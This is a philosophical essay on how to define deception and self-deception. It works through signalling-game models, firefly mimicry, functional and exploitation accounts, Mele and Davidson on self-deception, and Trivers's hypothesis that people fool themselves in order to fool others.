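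The philosopher Brian Skyrms used these games in 2010 to define deception without referring to intention. On his definition, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if senders also send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis keep the requirement that the sender benefit, because the benefit explains why the misleading signal keeps recurring and so is more than an accident. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose something, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good and the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the signal persists.

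A misleading signal can benefit its sender without being deceptive. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species with two equally common types of female, terrestrial and amphibious, and males who choose where to mate. An amphibious female gains 4 on dry land, nothing in the water and 12 on the beach. Sometimes she sends a signal that terrestrial females send twice as often, and the male takes her to dry land. She gains 4, but if he had known her type he would have taken her to the water and she would have gained nothing, so Skyrms counts her as benefiting. She also has a signal that both types send equally often. Because the male can't learn her type from it, he makes the safer choice and goes to the beach, where she gains 12. Her average gain from all the signals she sends is 4.5, so the misleading signal does worse than average and selection will make it rarer. Fallis and Lewis conclude that she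 may have sent it by accident, even though it left her better off than the truth would have.

This point also applies to people. A false statement is suspicious when the speaker makes statements of that kind partly because they help the speaker, not merely when this one happened to help.

### The firefly and its predator

Female fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash to attract males of their own kind. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate the flash and eat the males that arrive. In Davis's version, which uses invented species and numbers, a firefly is exploring a new part of the forest that holds a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2.

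At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash can be certain it has found a mate. Then a mutation makes predators flash too. A naive firefly, still responding as its ancestors did, treats the predator's flash as proof of a mate and lowers its probability that a predator is present from 1/6 to 0. The predator gets a meal and is more likely to leave offspring that flash the same way. The signal misinforms the receiver and benefits the sender, so it is deceptive.

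Over many generations, the prey may adapt. If every predator and every mate flashes, a flash shows only that the area isn't empty. The probability of a mate is then (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, and the probability of a predator is 1/3.

| What the area holds | Before a flash | Naive firefly, after a flash | Adapted firefly, after a flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
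| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the flash comes from a predator. The adapted firefly has doubled the probability it gives to the truth, from 1/6 to 1/3. If misleading a receiver means lowering the probability it gives to the truth, the predator's flash no longer misleads, so it no longer deceives. Davis compares this to an executive's defence that a lie isn't really a lie if everyone knows the company is lying.

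Skyrms's own measure avoids this result, because the flash still raises the probability of a mate when there is none. Fallis and Lewis reply that his measure is too broad. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn one over and find it empty. The probability you give each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so on Skyrms's measure seeing the first empty cup has misinformed you, even though you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate as a whole. They accept that the predatory firefly is therefore not deceptive once its prey has adapted, though they still call it sneaky.

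### How far does adaptation excuse the predator?

The result depends on predators flashing as reliably as mates do. If only a fraction *f* of them flash, the probability of a predator after a flash is

(*f*/6) ÷ (1/3 + *f*/6) = *f*/(2 + *f*),

which is greater than the original 1/6 only if *f* is above 2/5. Suppose that one predator in five flashes. A perfectly adapted firefly that meets one of them will lower the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/11. It has the right policy on average and is still misled on this occasion. Adaptation therefore excuses the predators only when mimicry is common.

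Fallis and Lewis also give an example of stable deception. They add a third type of female, purely aquatic, and make the three types equally common. Amphibious females send the usual "terrestrial" signal two times in nine, and terrestrial females send the usual "amphibious" signal equally often. After a "terrestrial" signal, a male that knows these frequencies lowers his probability that the female is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. If she is amphibious, the signal has misled him. He goes to the beach after either signal, which is where both types of female do best, so neither he nor they would gain by changing their behaviour. The executive's defence fails in a case like this, because a listener can know how often people lie without knowing which statements are lies.

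That leaves the case in which every predator flashes. A comment beneath Davis's essay proposes to measure the receiver's error by its effect on what the receiver does. Say that approaching a mate is worth 9 to the firefly, approaching a predator costs 12, and a wasted trip costs 3. (The numbers are invented.) Before any flash, the expected value of approaching is

9(1/3) − 12(1/6) − 3(1/2) = −0.5,

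so the firefly stays away. After a flash, it is 9(2/3) − 12(1/3) = 2, and the firefly approaches. If the area holds a predator, the true value is −12. The flash has moved the firefly's estimate from −0.5 to 2, further from the truth, even though the probability of a predator went up.

The commenter makes the same point with an example. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west, and meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest want the search to fail. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker, who knows these proportions, raises the probability of the true direction, north, from 1/4 to 1/3, but raises that of south from 1/4 to 2/3, and so walks directly away from the object.

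These examples show that accuracy about the true state can be the wrong thing to measure, but the commenter's measure has the same fault that Fallis and Lewis found in Skyrms's. When you turned over the empty third cup, the expected value of betting on the second cup went up. If the ball is under the first cup, that estimate has moved further from the truth, though nobody has deceived you. An account that uses this measure must rely on the sender's reward to distinguish deception from honest evidence that happens to mislead.

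Skyrms and Barrett instead give the flash a meaning that allows it to be false. They suppose that nature first selects a context and then a state within it. The signal gets its meaning only from contexts in which sender and receiver have the same interests, as when a female ready to mate signals to a male of her own species. The flash therefore means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female", and it is false when a predator sends it, however many predators do so. Likewise, "wolf" would still mean wolf if most people who shouted it were lying.

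This gives the right verdict on the firefly without calling the empty cup misleading. But, as Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge, the account assigns a signal no meaning if sender and receiver have no context in which their interests coincide. *Propositional content in signalling systems* by Jonathan Birch instead derives the meaning from the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest such arrangement may still be far away, and they construct a case in which this method might make a signal mean a state in which nobody ever sends it.

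Fallis and Lewis have since moved in this direction. Their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver. Their earlier willingness to excuse the predator is therefore weak support for excusing the executive. People rely on the ordinary meaning of a company's statements because other speakers use the same words honestly, and the company's reputation for lying does not change what the words mean.

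### Exploitation, or a function to mislead?

In 2019, Birch proposed another definition of deception, based on how the sender exploits the receiver. A signal is deceptive under this definition if it meets two conditions. First, the receiver responds as it does because that response would benefit the receiver in a state of the world other than the actual one, and the signal makes that other state more probable from the receiver's standpoint. Second, the signal is part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because the receiver's response benefits the sender in the actual state.

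The adapted firefly example fits both parts of the account. The firefly approaches a flash because approaching benefits it when a mate is there, and the flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3. Predators keep flashing because they eat the fireflies that approach them. Birch can therefore count the flash as deceptive without settling what it means or whether it makes the firefly's beliefs less accurate overall. The father with the keys is not a deceiver, since he has no strategy that persists because his son looks in the wrong place.

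Artiga and Paternotte think deception should not be defined in terms of signals or payoffs. A stick insect deceives birds by looking like a twig, but it is odd to say that it signals to them, since birds did not evolve to respond to twigs. Payoffs are also an unreliable guide to deception. They cite Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and then limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie hold back, it deceived him whether or not holding back left him worse off. People also sometimes tell lies that harm themselves and help the listener.

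They therefore count something as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. For animals' traits, they use "function" in the selected-effect sense. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm misinforms its group, but alarm calls exist because they carried true information about predators often enough. The false alarm is therefore a malfunction rather than deception, unlike the stick insect's shape, which was selected because it misinforms.

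The argument against requiring deception to benefit the deceiver is stronger for people than for animals. Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal whose deception harms the deceiver, so they invented examples, including a monkey that notices a rare predator and warns the group with the call for a different one. The call saves the others, though they flee in a less than ideal way, and makes the caller easier to catch. Such a trait could spread if the others were relatives. Fallis and Lewis reply that the caller's genes would then benefit, which they count as a benefit to the caller. The two definitions therefore seldom classify animal signals differently, but they do differ on a person who lies at their own expense. Fallis and Lewis concede that their framework may not capture every such case.

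Functions also require a history, which some rival definitions of deception leave out. McWhirter (2015), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, ties deception to misuse, where a sender uses a signal differently from the rest of its population. An observer could detect this from a snapshot of the population. Artiga and Paternotte object that if a sudden mutation made part of the population misuse a signal, this would at first be a collective error, and would become deception only if the misuse spread because it misled receivers. Oddly, on their view, the first predator to imitate a mating flash did not deceive its victim, although its descendants deceived theirs by doing exactly the same thing.

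The definition also leaves the meaning of "misinformation" unclear. If it means a false belief, insects may be unable to have one. If it means raising the probability of anything false, it includes cases that only hide the truth. For example, monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad and look alike, so a bird that sees a monarch gives some probability to its being a viceroy, but the monarch is not a deceiver. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, answer that a deceptive trait has the function of causing a *false representation*, and that it does so by partly copying a model, as the stick insect copies a twig. The bird that sees a monarch fails to learn which butterfly it is, but forms no false representation.

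The answer requires an account of what the receiver represents. If the adapted firefly represented only "mate or predator", a predator's flash would cause a true representation, and the original difficulty would return. The functional definition therefore needs a theory of meaning like Skyrms and Barrett's. Birch's definition does not need one, which is an advantage, at least for signals.

In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez raises a further objection to the whole approach. He treats sender and receiver as partners who manage a single communication channel, each with their own measure of how badly it distorts messages. Davis, in *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, explains that a signalling game has the same structure as the engineer's chain of source, encoder, channel and decoder. Martínez finds cases in which the partners cooperate perfectly and neither exploits the other, but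 which would still count as deceptive under theories like Skyrms's. His main target is Skyrms, whose measure of misinformation is already too broad, as the street performer's cups show. But the objection is a reason for caution whenever we infer deception from a distorted message and a satisfied sender, because a receiver can also have reasons to accept some distortion.

### Wanting the result without seeing how it comes about

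Artiga and Paternotte's definition covers people who lie on purpose. In 2023, the philosopher Vladimir Krstić used a similar definition to argue that people can also deceive without intending to. He uses Justin Garson's theory of *selected-effect functions*, which is broader than the evolutionary account of the heart given earlier. On Garson's theory, a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped things of its kind multiply or outlast their rivals in the same population. Zebras' stripes deter biting flies, and striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, do not have offspring, but some last while their neighbours disappear. A synapse can therefore gain a new function during an animal's life, as the animal learns what brings rewards.

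Garson also holds that a thing's function is the first useful step in the chain of its effects. The heart's function is to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a beneficial *result* of its beating. Krstić applies this distinction to the western hog-nosed snake, which plays dead when a predator threatens it. His analysis has four conditions:

1. The behaviour has a beneficial result. Playing dead deters predators.
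2. It produces the result by misleading. The predator leaves because it takes the snake for dead.
3. Misleading is the function of the behaviour.
4. The behaviour does mislead someone, at least partly because that is its function.

Krstić needs only the last two conditions to define deception. The first two explain why the behaviour exists. If the snake also fools a passing animal that would never have eaten it, it has deceived that animal without gaining anything. Krstić illustrates the difference between deceiving and gaining with a swindler who writes that your uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and asks for $10 to cover the transfer. The swindler gets the money without deceiving you if you know the story is false but send the $10 out of pity, and he deceives you without getting the money if you believe the story but have nothing to send.

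Given this distinction, an agent can aim at the result of its behaviour without knowing the behaviour's function. The predatory firefly flashes to attract prey, but it doesn't know that the prey expects a mate. Krstić argues that people are often in the same position. He calls someone *deceptive* if the function of their behaviour is to mislead, and *deceitful* if they also intend to mislead, so the firefly is deceptive but not deceitful.

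One of his examples is a job candidate who has applied for academic posts for years, has lost faith in his research and badly needs the money. He follows the usual advice not to be himself, and presents a calm professional with a tightly organised research programme. He wants the job and may never think about what the committee will believe. But candidates follow this advice because it gets them hired, and it works because committees believe the performance.

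Krstić grants that some candidates indirectly intend to mislead the committee, because they foresee that it will be misled and accept this. Law and ethics also treat a man who blows up a bus to kill his wife as intending the other passengers' deaths, if he foresees and accepts them. But other candidates never notice that the committee will be misled, so they cannot accept that consequence. Krstić also answers the objection that everyone present knows an interview is a performance. He points out that everyone at a poker table expects bluffs too, but players still mislead each other because nobody knows which bets are bluffs.

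The second reply is more serious for another of his examples, a middle-aged television presenter who wears make-up to look younger. The presenter thinks of looking young as part of the job and does not consider what viewers will believe about his age. But most viewers know that presenters wear make-up. If they add five years to every presenter's apparent age, they have adapted, like the firefly, and will get his age about right. A presenter without make-up would then seem older than he is. The make-up deceives these viewers only if they allow too little for it, and we cannot find out whether they do by asking what the make-up is for.

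The purest case of ignorance comes from Renaissance Venice, where women widened their pupils with extract of the belladonna plant because people found wide pupils beautiful. Krstić cites modern research which found that pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them, and that men are most attracted to women with large pupils. He suggests that the men found these women beautiful because they seemed aroused. The women could not have known this. They succeeded in looking attractive by unknowingly giving a false impression.

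The example depends on that explanation of why large pupils attract. If men simply like large pupils, as they may like blue eyes, nobody was misled about anything except the natural size of the pupils. The example also depends on how we describe the behaviour. Garson identifies a thing's function with the first useful step in the chain of effects. Belladonna first widens the pupils, and any false impression comes later. Krstić gets his result by assigning the function to the widened pupils rather than to the use of belladonna. This may be the right choice, but it does not follow from the theory alone.

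### The charge of circularity

Krstić anticipates the objection that his argument is circular. He uses the candidate, the presenter and the Venetian women to show that deception doesn't require intention, but he relies on his own analysis to show that they were deceiving anyone. Someone who thinks that deception requires intention will deny that these are cases of deception.

Krstić answers that other theories support his view. On Skyrms's account, the candidate's manner carries misinformation about what sort of person he is, and candidates systematically benefit from it. On Birch's account, the committee hires people who seem professional because it benefits when they really are, and the candidate exploits this policy. Krstić also matches each case with an animal that biologists already call deceptive. Some monarch butterflies lack the poison that protects the others but benefit from looking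 the same, as weak candidates benefit from resembling strong ones. Other animals have markings that make their real horns look bigger, much as make-up exaggerates existing features.

This partly answers the charge by showing that his verdicts don't depend on the details of his own theory, and that treating the firefly and the candidate differently needs a justification. But Skyrms and Birch designed their theories to cover creatures without intentions, so both leave intention out. A traditional philosopher could accept both theories for fireflies and still say that we hold people to a different standard because people can have intentions. Krstić's other evidence, that we feel tricked when we discover such things, doesn't depend on any theory, but it is limited because people can also feel tricked by a coincidence.

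For the functional criterion, which cases we call "deception" matters less than why the behaviour exists. The candidate's performance and the father's mistake about the keys both cause false beliefs unintentionally, but only the performance exists because it causes a false belief, so we should expect more behaviour like it. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), Krstić says that he first planned to treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but that arguments from Fallis and from Artiga and Paternotte persuaded him to adopt the functional view. He now applies it to self-deception as well.

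### Can a single act have a history?

Selection works on things that recur. Fireflies have flashed for many generations, but a person may say a particular sentence only once. If functions come from selection, it isn't obvious how that sentence could have a function.

Artiga and Paternotte say that intentions can also provide functions. A screwdriver is for driving screws even if it has never been used, because someone made it for that purpose. They say that Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with "that woman" likewise had the function of causing a false belief, because he intended it to. They mention an opposing view in the philosopher Smith's work that only a copy of something earlier has a function, so an intention on a single occasion cannot provide one.

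On this account, a one-off lie has the function of misleading because the speaker intends to mislead. This cannot explain unintentional deception, where the speaker has no such intention. The function must then come from somewhere else, which means that the act must belong to a pattern.

People can acquire such patterns in several ways. Candidates copy advice from one another and pass on the advice that gets people hired. Ben Hoffman's imaginary marketing company keeps whichever slogans sell. One person's habits can also compete with each other, like the coloured balls in the urn. Say the colleague used to give cautious dates on some days and hopeful ones on others. People frowned at the cautious dates and thanked the colleague for the hopeful ones, and gradually the colleague gave only hopeful ones. The fifth deadline is then a product of that selection, even though nobody had proposed that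 particular Friday before.

The habit has the function of misleading only if the false belief was what earned the reward. A false slogan might sell because people like the tune, in which case its falsehood is a by-product, like the sound of the heart. The people who thanked the colleague believed the hopeful date, and would not have thanked the colleague for it had they known when the work would really be finished. If that is why the habit survived, the colleague's promises work by misleading, as the predatory firefly's flash does. They don't work that way if people thanked the colleague merely for naming a date, whatever it was.

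Whether an act counts as deception also depends on how broadly we define the pattern it belongs to. The colleague's first deadline was the only one of its kind if we count only promises about this piece of work, but it may have been the hundredth if we count every time they told someone what that person wanted to hear. Garson's theory has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, so an observer can pick one broad enough to find a suspicious history behind almost any mistake. The only protection is to ask whether acts of the chosen kind really did compete with honest alternatives and win because they misled. An observer who has seen only one act and knows nothing of what came before it has no grounds under the functional definitions for calling it deception, unless they can show that the agent intended to deceive.

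## Is someone who believes their own falsehood dishonest?

A man keeps bragging that he is great at his job, although his friend has seen him fail at many of his tasks. The friend has no reason to think he is lying, and tells him to stop deceiving himself. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, asks what could justify this remark. The man's error alone is not enough, because people are often wrong about themselves without deceiving anyone. If the colleague believed in all five deadlines, we can likewise ask whether they deceived themselves or just guessed badly.

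### Deceiver and victim in one person

If self-deception must be intentional, as the traditional definition of deception requires, it looks impossible for two reasons. A swindler who passes off brass as gold believes it is brass, while the buyer believes it is gold. Someone who played both parts would have to believe both things at once. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls this the static puzzle. His dynamic puzzle is how anyone could carry out the deception, since a swindler can't fool a buyer who knows the plan, and self-deceivers would know their own plans.

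People can avoid both puzzles by waiting. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day. He knows this is false but expects to forget that, and weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike intentionally deceives himself, but by the time the trick works he no longer remembers the truth or the plan. The man who brags about his job has no such delay, since he may fail at something in the morning and boast in the afternoon.

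Some philosophers conclude that literal self-deception never happens, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* attributes to Haight. Others still hold that self-deception is intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, most of this second group separate the deceiver from the victim, either in time, as in Ike's case, or within the mind.

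### Carlos and his driving test

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, puts the division within the mind. His example is Carlos, who is about to take a driving test he has already failed twice. His instructor has been discouraging, but Carlos knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. He can see that the evidence as a whole points to failure. But he hates failing at anything, so believing he will pass would hurt less. This gives him a motive to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true. He dwells on the examiner and his charm, pushes the two failures into the background, and comes to believe that he will pass.

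In Davidson's view, Carlos still remembers the bad news. It prompted his efforts to believe otherwise, and he has to keep them up because reality and memory continue to threaten the pleasant belief. Carlos therefore believes both that he will fail and that he will pass. Davidson thinks nobody can believe an obvious contradiction such as "I will pass and I will not pass", but that people can believe each half if they never put the two together. He supposes a boundary in the mind keeps the halves apart. The boundary also shuts out Carlos's usual principle of believing whatever his total evidence makes most probable. The wish to avoid pain causes Carlos to suspend this principle but gives him no reason to doubt it, and for Davidson this is the irrational step.

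Carlos acts to change what he believes, but he doesn't lie to himself. Lying to himself would mean acting on an intention while also intending not to notice it, and Davidson thinks such an intention would defeat itself.

Krstić objects that if one part of the mind deceives another, the self does not deceive itself. This is a good objection to theories that divide the mind into small agents, but Davidson's boundary only keeps beliefs apart and does not deceive anyone. The lack of independent evidence for this boundary is a more serious problem. Davidson accepts that introspection does not reveal such boundaries and calls them "conceptual aids" for describing irrational people coherently. We need them only if self-deceivers hold both beliefs.

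### Bias without a plan

Mele argues that self-deceivers need not have both beliefs, and need not intend to deceive themselves. In one ordinary sense, he points out, being deceived just means being mistaken, as when someone says "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car". He proposes four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive themselves in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
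2. The person handles relevant evidence in a way that a motive has biased.
3. This biased handling causes the belief, and does so in the normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence that the person has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

His example is Sid, who is fond of Roz, a classmate he often studies with. Roz refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid wants her to love him, so he decides that she is playing hard to get and takes her refusals as evidence of her love.

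Sid can deceive himself without planning to, because people make similar mistakes when they have nothing at stake. For example, they tend to think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. They also notice vivid evidence more than dull evidence, and look more for facts that confirm an idea than for facts that refute it. Mele suggests that a wish can trigger these biases. If Sid's wish makes the evenings of shared study more vivid to him than the refusals, he will misjudge Roz without intending to.

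In a study by Ziva Kunda that Mele cites, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men, whom the article did not threaten, showed no such pattern. The threatened women may have searched harder for flaws or read less carefully. We don't need to suppose, in either case, that they first found the article convincing and then set out to change their own minds.

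Some psychologists think they have shown that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim found that participants who wrongly denied that a recorded voice was their own still showed the skin responses that usually go with recognising it. Mele replies that the body may react to a voice before the person forms any belief about whose it is. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so Gur and Sackeim's participants may only have sensed that the voice was familiar.

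George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some that higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that lower tolerance was. On a second trial, people's tolerance tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to change it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they had not tried and also believed, unconsciously, that they had. Mele accepts that they tried but sees no need for the unconscious belief, because they wanted good news and thought a change would be good news, which is enough to explain what they did. He seems right, but the experiment is useful for the functional criterion either way, because a goal explains the pattern better than the participants' own reports do.

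The colleague's refusal of the Saturday train ticket doesn't show contradictory beliefs either. They could refuse it while thinking Friday more likely than not, and Mele counts any credence above 0.5 as a belief.

Talbott argues that we need intentions to explain why people deceive themselves on some occasions and not others. Don, another of Mele's characters, persuades himself that a journal was wrong to reject his paper. Earlier, he may have wanted just as much to believe that the paper was ready to submit, yet he spent another week improving it. On Talbott's view, Don must have decided to deceive himself only the second time. Mele replies that something must also explain Don's decision, and that whatever explains it may explain the bias directly. For example, Don may have been anxious not to submit a bad paper but much less worried about wrongly blaming the referees.

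In later work, as Krstić describes it, Mele develops this answer with a theory on which people test claims mainly to avoid the errors that would cost them most. A simplified calculation shows how this produces bias. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim would cost someone *a*, and wrongly rejecting it would cost them *b*. If their credence in the claim is *p*, accepting it has an expected cost of *a*(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected cost of *bp*. Accepting it is cheaper when

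*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Say that Sid would lose 1 by wrongly accepting that Roz loves him, and 9 by wrongly giving up on her. He should then accept it at any credence above 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and nobody needs to do the sum consciously.)

The same rule can explain why people sometimes deceive themselves into believing painful things. Davidson mentions a jealous person who finds evidence everywhere for their worst suspicions. If wrongly trusting a partner would be nine times as bad for this person as wrongly suspecting them, they will trust the partner only if their credence that the partner is faithful is above 0.9.

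### When is a biased belief more than a mistake?

Krstić objects that Mele's account counts mere mistakes as deception. He uses a story from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which your donkey and mine graze in the same field. If I shoot yours because I take it to be mine, I have made a mistake. If I aim at mine but it moves as I fire and the bullet hits yours, that is an accident. Krstić compares Sid to the person who made the mistake. Sid was trying to reach a true belief but reasoned badly, so his wish explains why he believes that Roz loves him, but not why the belief is false.

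Mele could reply that Sid's error is not like shooting the wrong donkey, because his wish would push him the same way next time. This shows that the error is regular, but not that it has a function. A heart regularly makes a sound, but making that sound is not its function. Similarly, a wish could distort someone's judgement every time without that distortion being the function of the behaviour.

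Krstić applies his account of deception between people to self-deception. People deceive themselves about something if three conditions hold. First, they act in some way because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of an unconscious strategy. Second, the function of acting that way in that context is to mislead. Third, they are misled as a result. They need not intend to mislead themselves, though they may. They may even know that their behavior makes them feel better without knowing that it does so by misleading them.

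The man who brags about his job might feel anxious after each failure, blame his boss for managing him badly, and then feel better. On Mele's account, he is self-deceived if his wish to be good at the job has biased how he treats the evidence and so led him to a false belief that his own evidence contradicts. Krstić agrees, but only if blaming the boss has the function of misleading in this context. The two also agree about Sid. Krstić first uses him to show that Mele's account counts mere mistakes as self-deception, but then says that Sid does deceive himself, because the function of his rationalisations is to mislead.

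Mele describes a case, for another purpose, that separates the accounts more clearly. Beth is a 12-year-old whose father died some months ago. She likes looking at photographs of the two of them playing together, and avoids memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. As a result, she comes to believe falsely that he cared more for her than for anyone else. Mele treats this as self-deception without any intention to deceive. But if Beth looks at the photographs because she enjoys them, misleading her is probably not the function of looking at them, and her false belief is a by-product, which makes it a mistake on Krstić's account.

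His account gives the better answer. A broad reading of the functional criterion would make Beth dishonest, because comfort rather than accuracy explains which memories she dwells on. That seems too harsh. The criterion is more plausible if it requires that the false belief itself serve a goal other than accuracy, not just that something serving such a goal happens to produce the belief.

This requirement is hard to apply, even to the man with the job. When his boss really is at fault, blaming the boss is both accurate and soothing. He may have a habit of blaming others that persists because it soothes him, whether or not he is right. If he blames his boss as readily when the boss is at fault as when he himself is, the habit may serve to comfort him, and the falsehoods may be by-products. If he blames his boss mainly for his own failures, there is a stronger case that the habit's function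 is to mislead. Krstić accepts that identifying functions is a further task. He gives the example of a man who ignores signs that his wife married him for money, and who may only be avoiding something painful.

Krstić's account also has trouble explaining self-deception that brings no benefit. He describes parents who convinced themselves that they were to blame for their child's death from leukaemia. If functions come from selection, it isn't clear why such behaviour would have been selected. Krstić answers that harmful traits can persist for a long time, either because selection has not yet removed them or because society tolerates them. This explains how the behaviour could survive, but he would still have to show that it, or some wider habit it belongs to, once spread because it misled people.

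### An argument for hidden motives

To use Krstić's definition, we need some way to tell what a person's behaviour is for when they would sincerely deny it. Davis addressed this problem in 2020, when he coined "algorithmic intent". He argued that consciousness, whatever it is, must be among the causes of people's talk about being conscious, because otherwise it would be a coincidence that their words described it. Similarly, he argued, people don't keep getting what they want for no reason, so intent, whatever it is, must be among the causes of *optimised* behaviour, meaning behaviour that systematically brings about results that rank high on some recognisable scale of preferences.

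We can recognise such behaviour because we can predict it better from its goal than from what we know about its mechanism. Davis also looks at what happens when something goes wrong. If someone scrambles a bookshelf that a woman is putting in order, she will notice and sort the books again. A typical sorting program will not detect that someone has shuffled a part of the list it has already sorted.

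A hidden motive is then a goal that predicts people's behavior better than the goal they sincerely report. Davis takes an example from Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler. Monkeys and apes groom each other's fur, apparently to remove dirt and parasites. But they spend longer on this than hygiene requires, and mostly groom others rather than themselves. How long a species spends grooming is related to the size of its social groups, not to how much fur it has. These facts are puzzling if grooming is only for hygiene, but make sense if it also builds trust between allies. Grooming does remove parasites, so it serves the obvious purpose as well as the hidden one.

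In another of Davis's examples, a father tries to talk calmly with his unruly teenage son about their feelings and needs, but he is afraid he will lose control and make threats. He tends to lose control precisely when staying calm isn't getting him what he wants. Davis contrasts this with forgetting to carry the one when adding 143 and 28, which is an honest error, like claiming that 57 is prime. The father's outbursts are different because we can predict them from what he wants.

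The father's outbursts could have a simpler explanation, however. Failure is frustrating, so people may lose their temper when staying calm doesn't work, even if shouting gets them nothing. To separate the two explanations, we could look at how the father behaves when he is equally frustrated with his employer, whom he can't intimidate. If he shouts at his employer too, frustration alone may explain the outbursts. If he loses control only with people who might give in, his outbursts look more like a way of getting what he wants.

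Davis's example of an online gamer is closer to self-deception. The gamer used a loophole and was outraged when the game's administrators called this cheating, sincerely protesting that nobody could have known it was against the rules. The gamer had conveniently forgotten telling teammates, on first finding the loophole, not to mention it to the administrators, and remembered this only later. That instruction made sense only if the gamer already expected the administrators to object.

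Davis suggests using the word "algorithmic" to describe what a system's behaviour is optimised for rather than how it feels to be that system. *Algorithmic honesty* then means sending signals that were selected because they make receivers' beliefs more accurate, and *algorithmic deception* means sending signals that were selected because they make those beliefs less accurate. *Algorithmic fraud* is deception that also moves resources to the sender. If the colleague's hopeful dates persist because they mislead people, they are algorithmically deceptive. If they also win the colleague payments that accurate dates would not have won, they are algorithmically fraudulent.

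The adapted firefly, which becomes more accurate on average when it sees a predator's flash, is a problem for these definitions too. They can also confuse arguments between people, because a listener may miss the qualifying adjective and hear an accusation of deliberate fraud. Davis admits that people will probably abuse such terms to accuse their rivals, but says he is only allowed to care about which descriptions are shortest. One reader replied that people want other things from their words too, and that most talk about intent is about humans, for whom the older meaning may be clearer.

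### Fooling oneself to fool others

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation for why minds mislead themselves. If animals often deceive each other, selection will favour those that are good at spotting deception. This in turn will favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives. People who believe what they are saying have nothing to hide, so they won't give themselves away by sweating, croaking or avoiding the listener's eye, as someone who knows they are lying might.

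Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two advantages. Self-deceivers avoid the mental effort that lying usually takes, and they may face less retribution if others discover the deception. Overrating themselves also lets people show more confidence than they should, which brings social benefits. On this hypothesis, the man who brags about his job may gain more from persuading his employer than from feeling better about his failures.

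The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, finds this convincing when there is someone else to fool, but not as an explanation of optimism that only motivates the optimist. Suppose a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth the risk, but a person attempts only ventures they think have more than a 50 per cent chance. Evolution could solve this by making them believe the chance is 70 per cent, or by lowering their threshold to 30 per cent and leaving their estimate unchanged.

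Pinker argues that the lower threshold is better because people use the same information for more than one decision. If you always dress too warmly, you could correct this by setting your thermometer to read five degrees too high. But on a 30°F night it would read 35°F, and you would leave your potted plants outside to freeze. You would do better to change your rule about when to put on a sweater. The argument changes when there is an audience, because a false belief can then be useful in a way that no change of threshold would be.

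Pinker also thinks that self-deception requires two representations, an accurate one and an inflated one, and that the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. The inflated one is for the audience, while the accurate one keeps the person in touch with reality. Without the accurate one, he says, there is only error or bias. Mele had argued the opposite about Trivers's hypothesis, saying that an unconscious belief in the truth does nothing to hide a deception and might produce the telltale signs that self-deception is supposed to remove, much as Gur and Sackeim's participants reacted to their own voices. If fooling others were the only advantage of self-deception, it would be better not to have the true belief.

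Both arguments describe a real risk. If the colleague had no accurate estimate of when they would finish, they might buy the Saturday ticket and waste the money. If they kept an accurate estimate, it might show in their voice when they promised Friday. Whether keeping one is better depends on how much they need the truth for their own decisions and how closely other people watch them. We can't determine from the hypothesis which of these two arrangements evolution produced, or whether it produced both.

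Davis is wary of the popular summary that we deceive ourselves in order to deceive others, because it implies more central planning than is necessary. Parts of the mind can work against each other without any part directing the others. He also suggests that evolution may have favored hidden motives over outright lying because keeping one map of the world for ourselves and another for our victims could take a lot of effort. If so, many people who mislead others may have only the misleading map. Pinker would call them biased, not self-deceived, but the functional criterion still applies to them because it depends on what explains a belief, not on how many beliefs there are.

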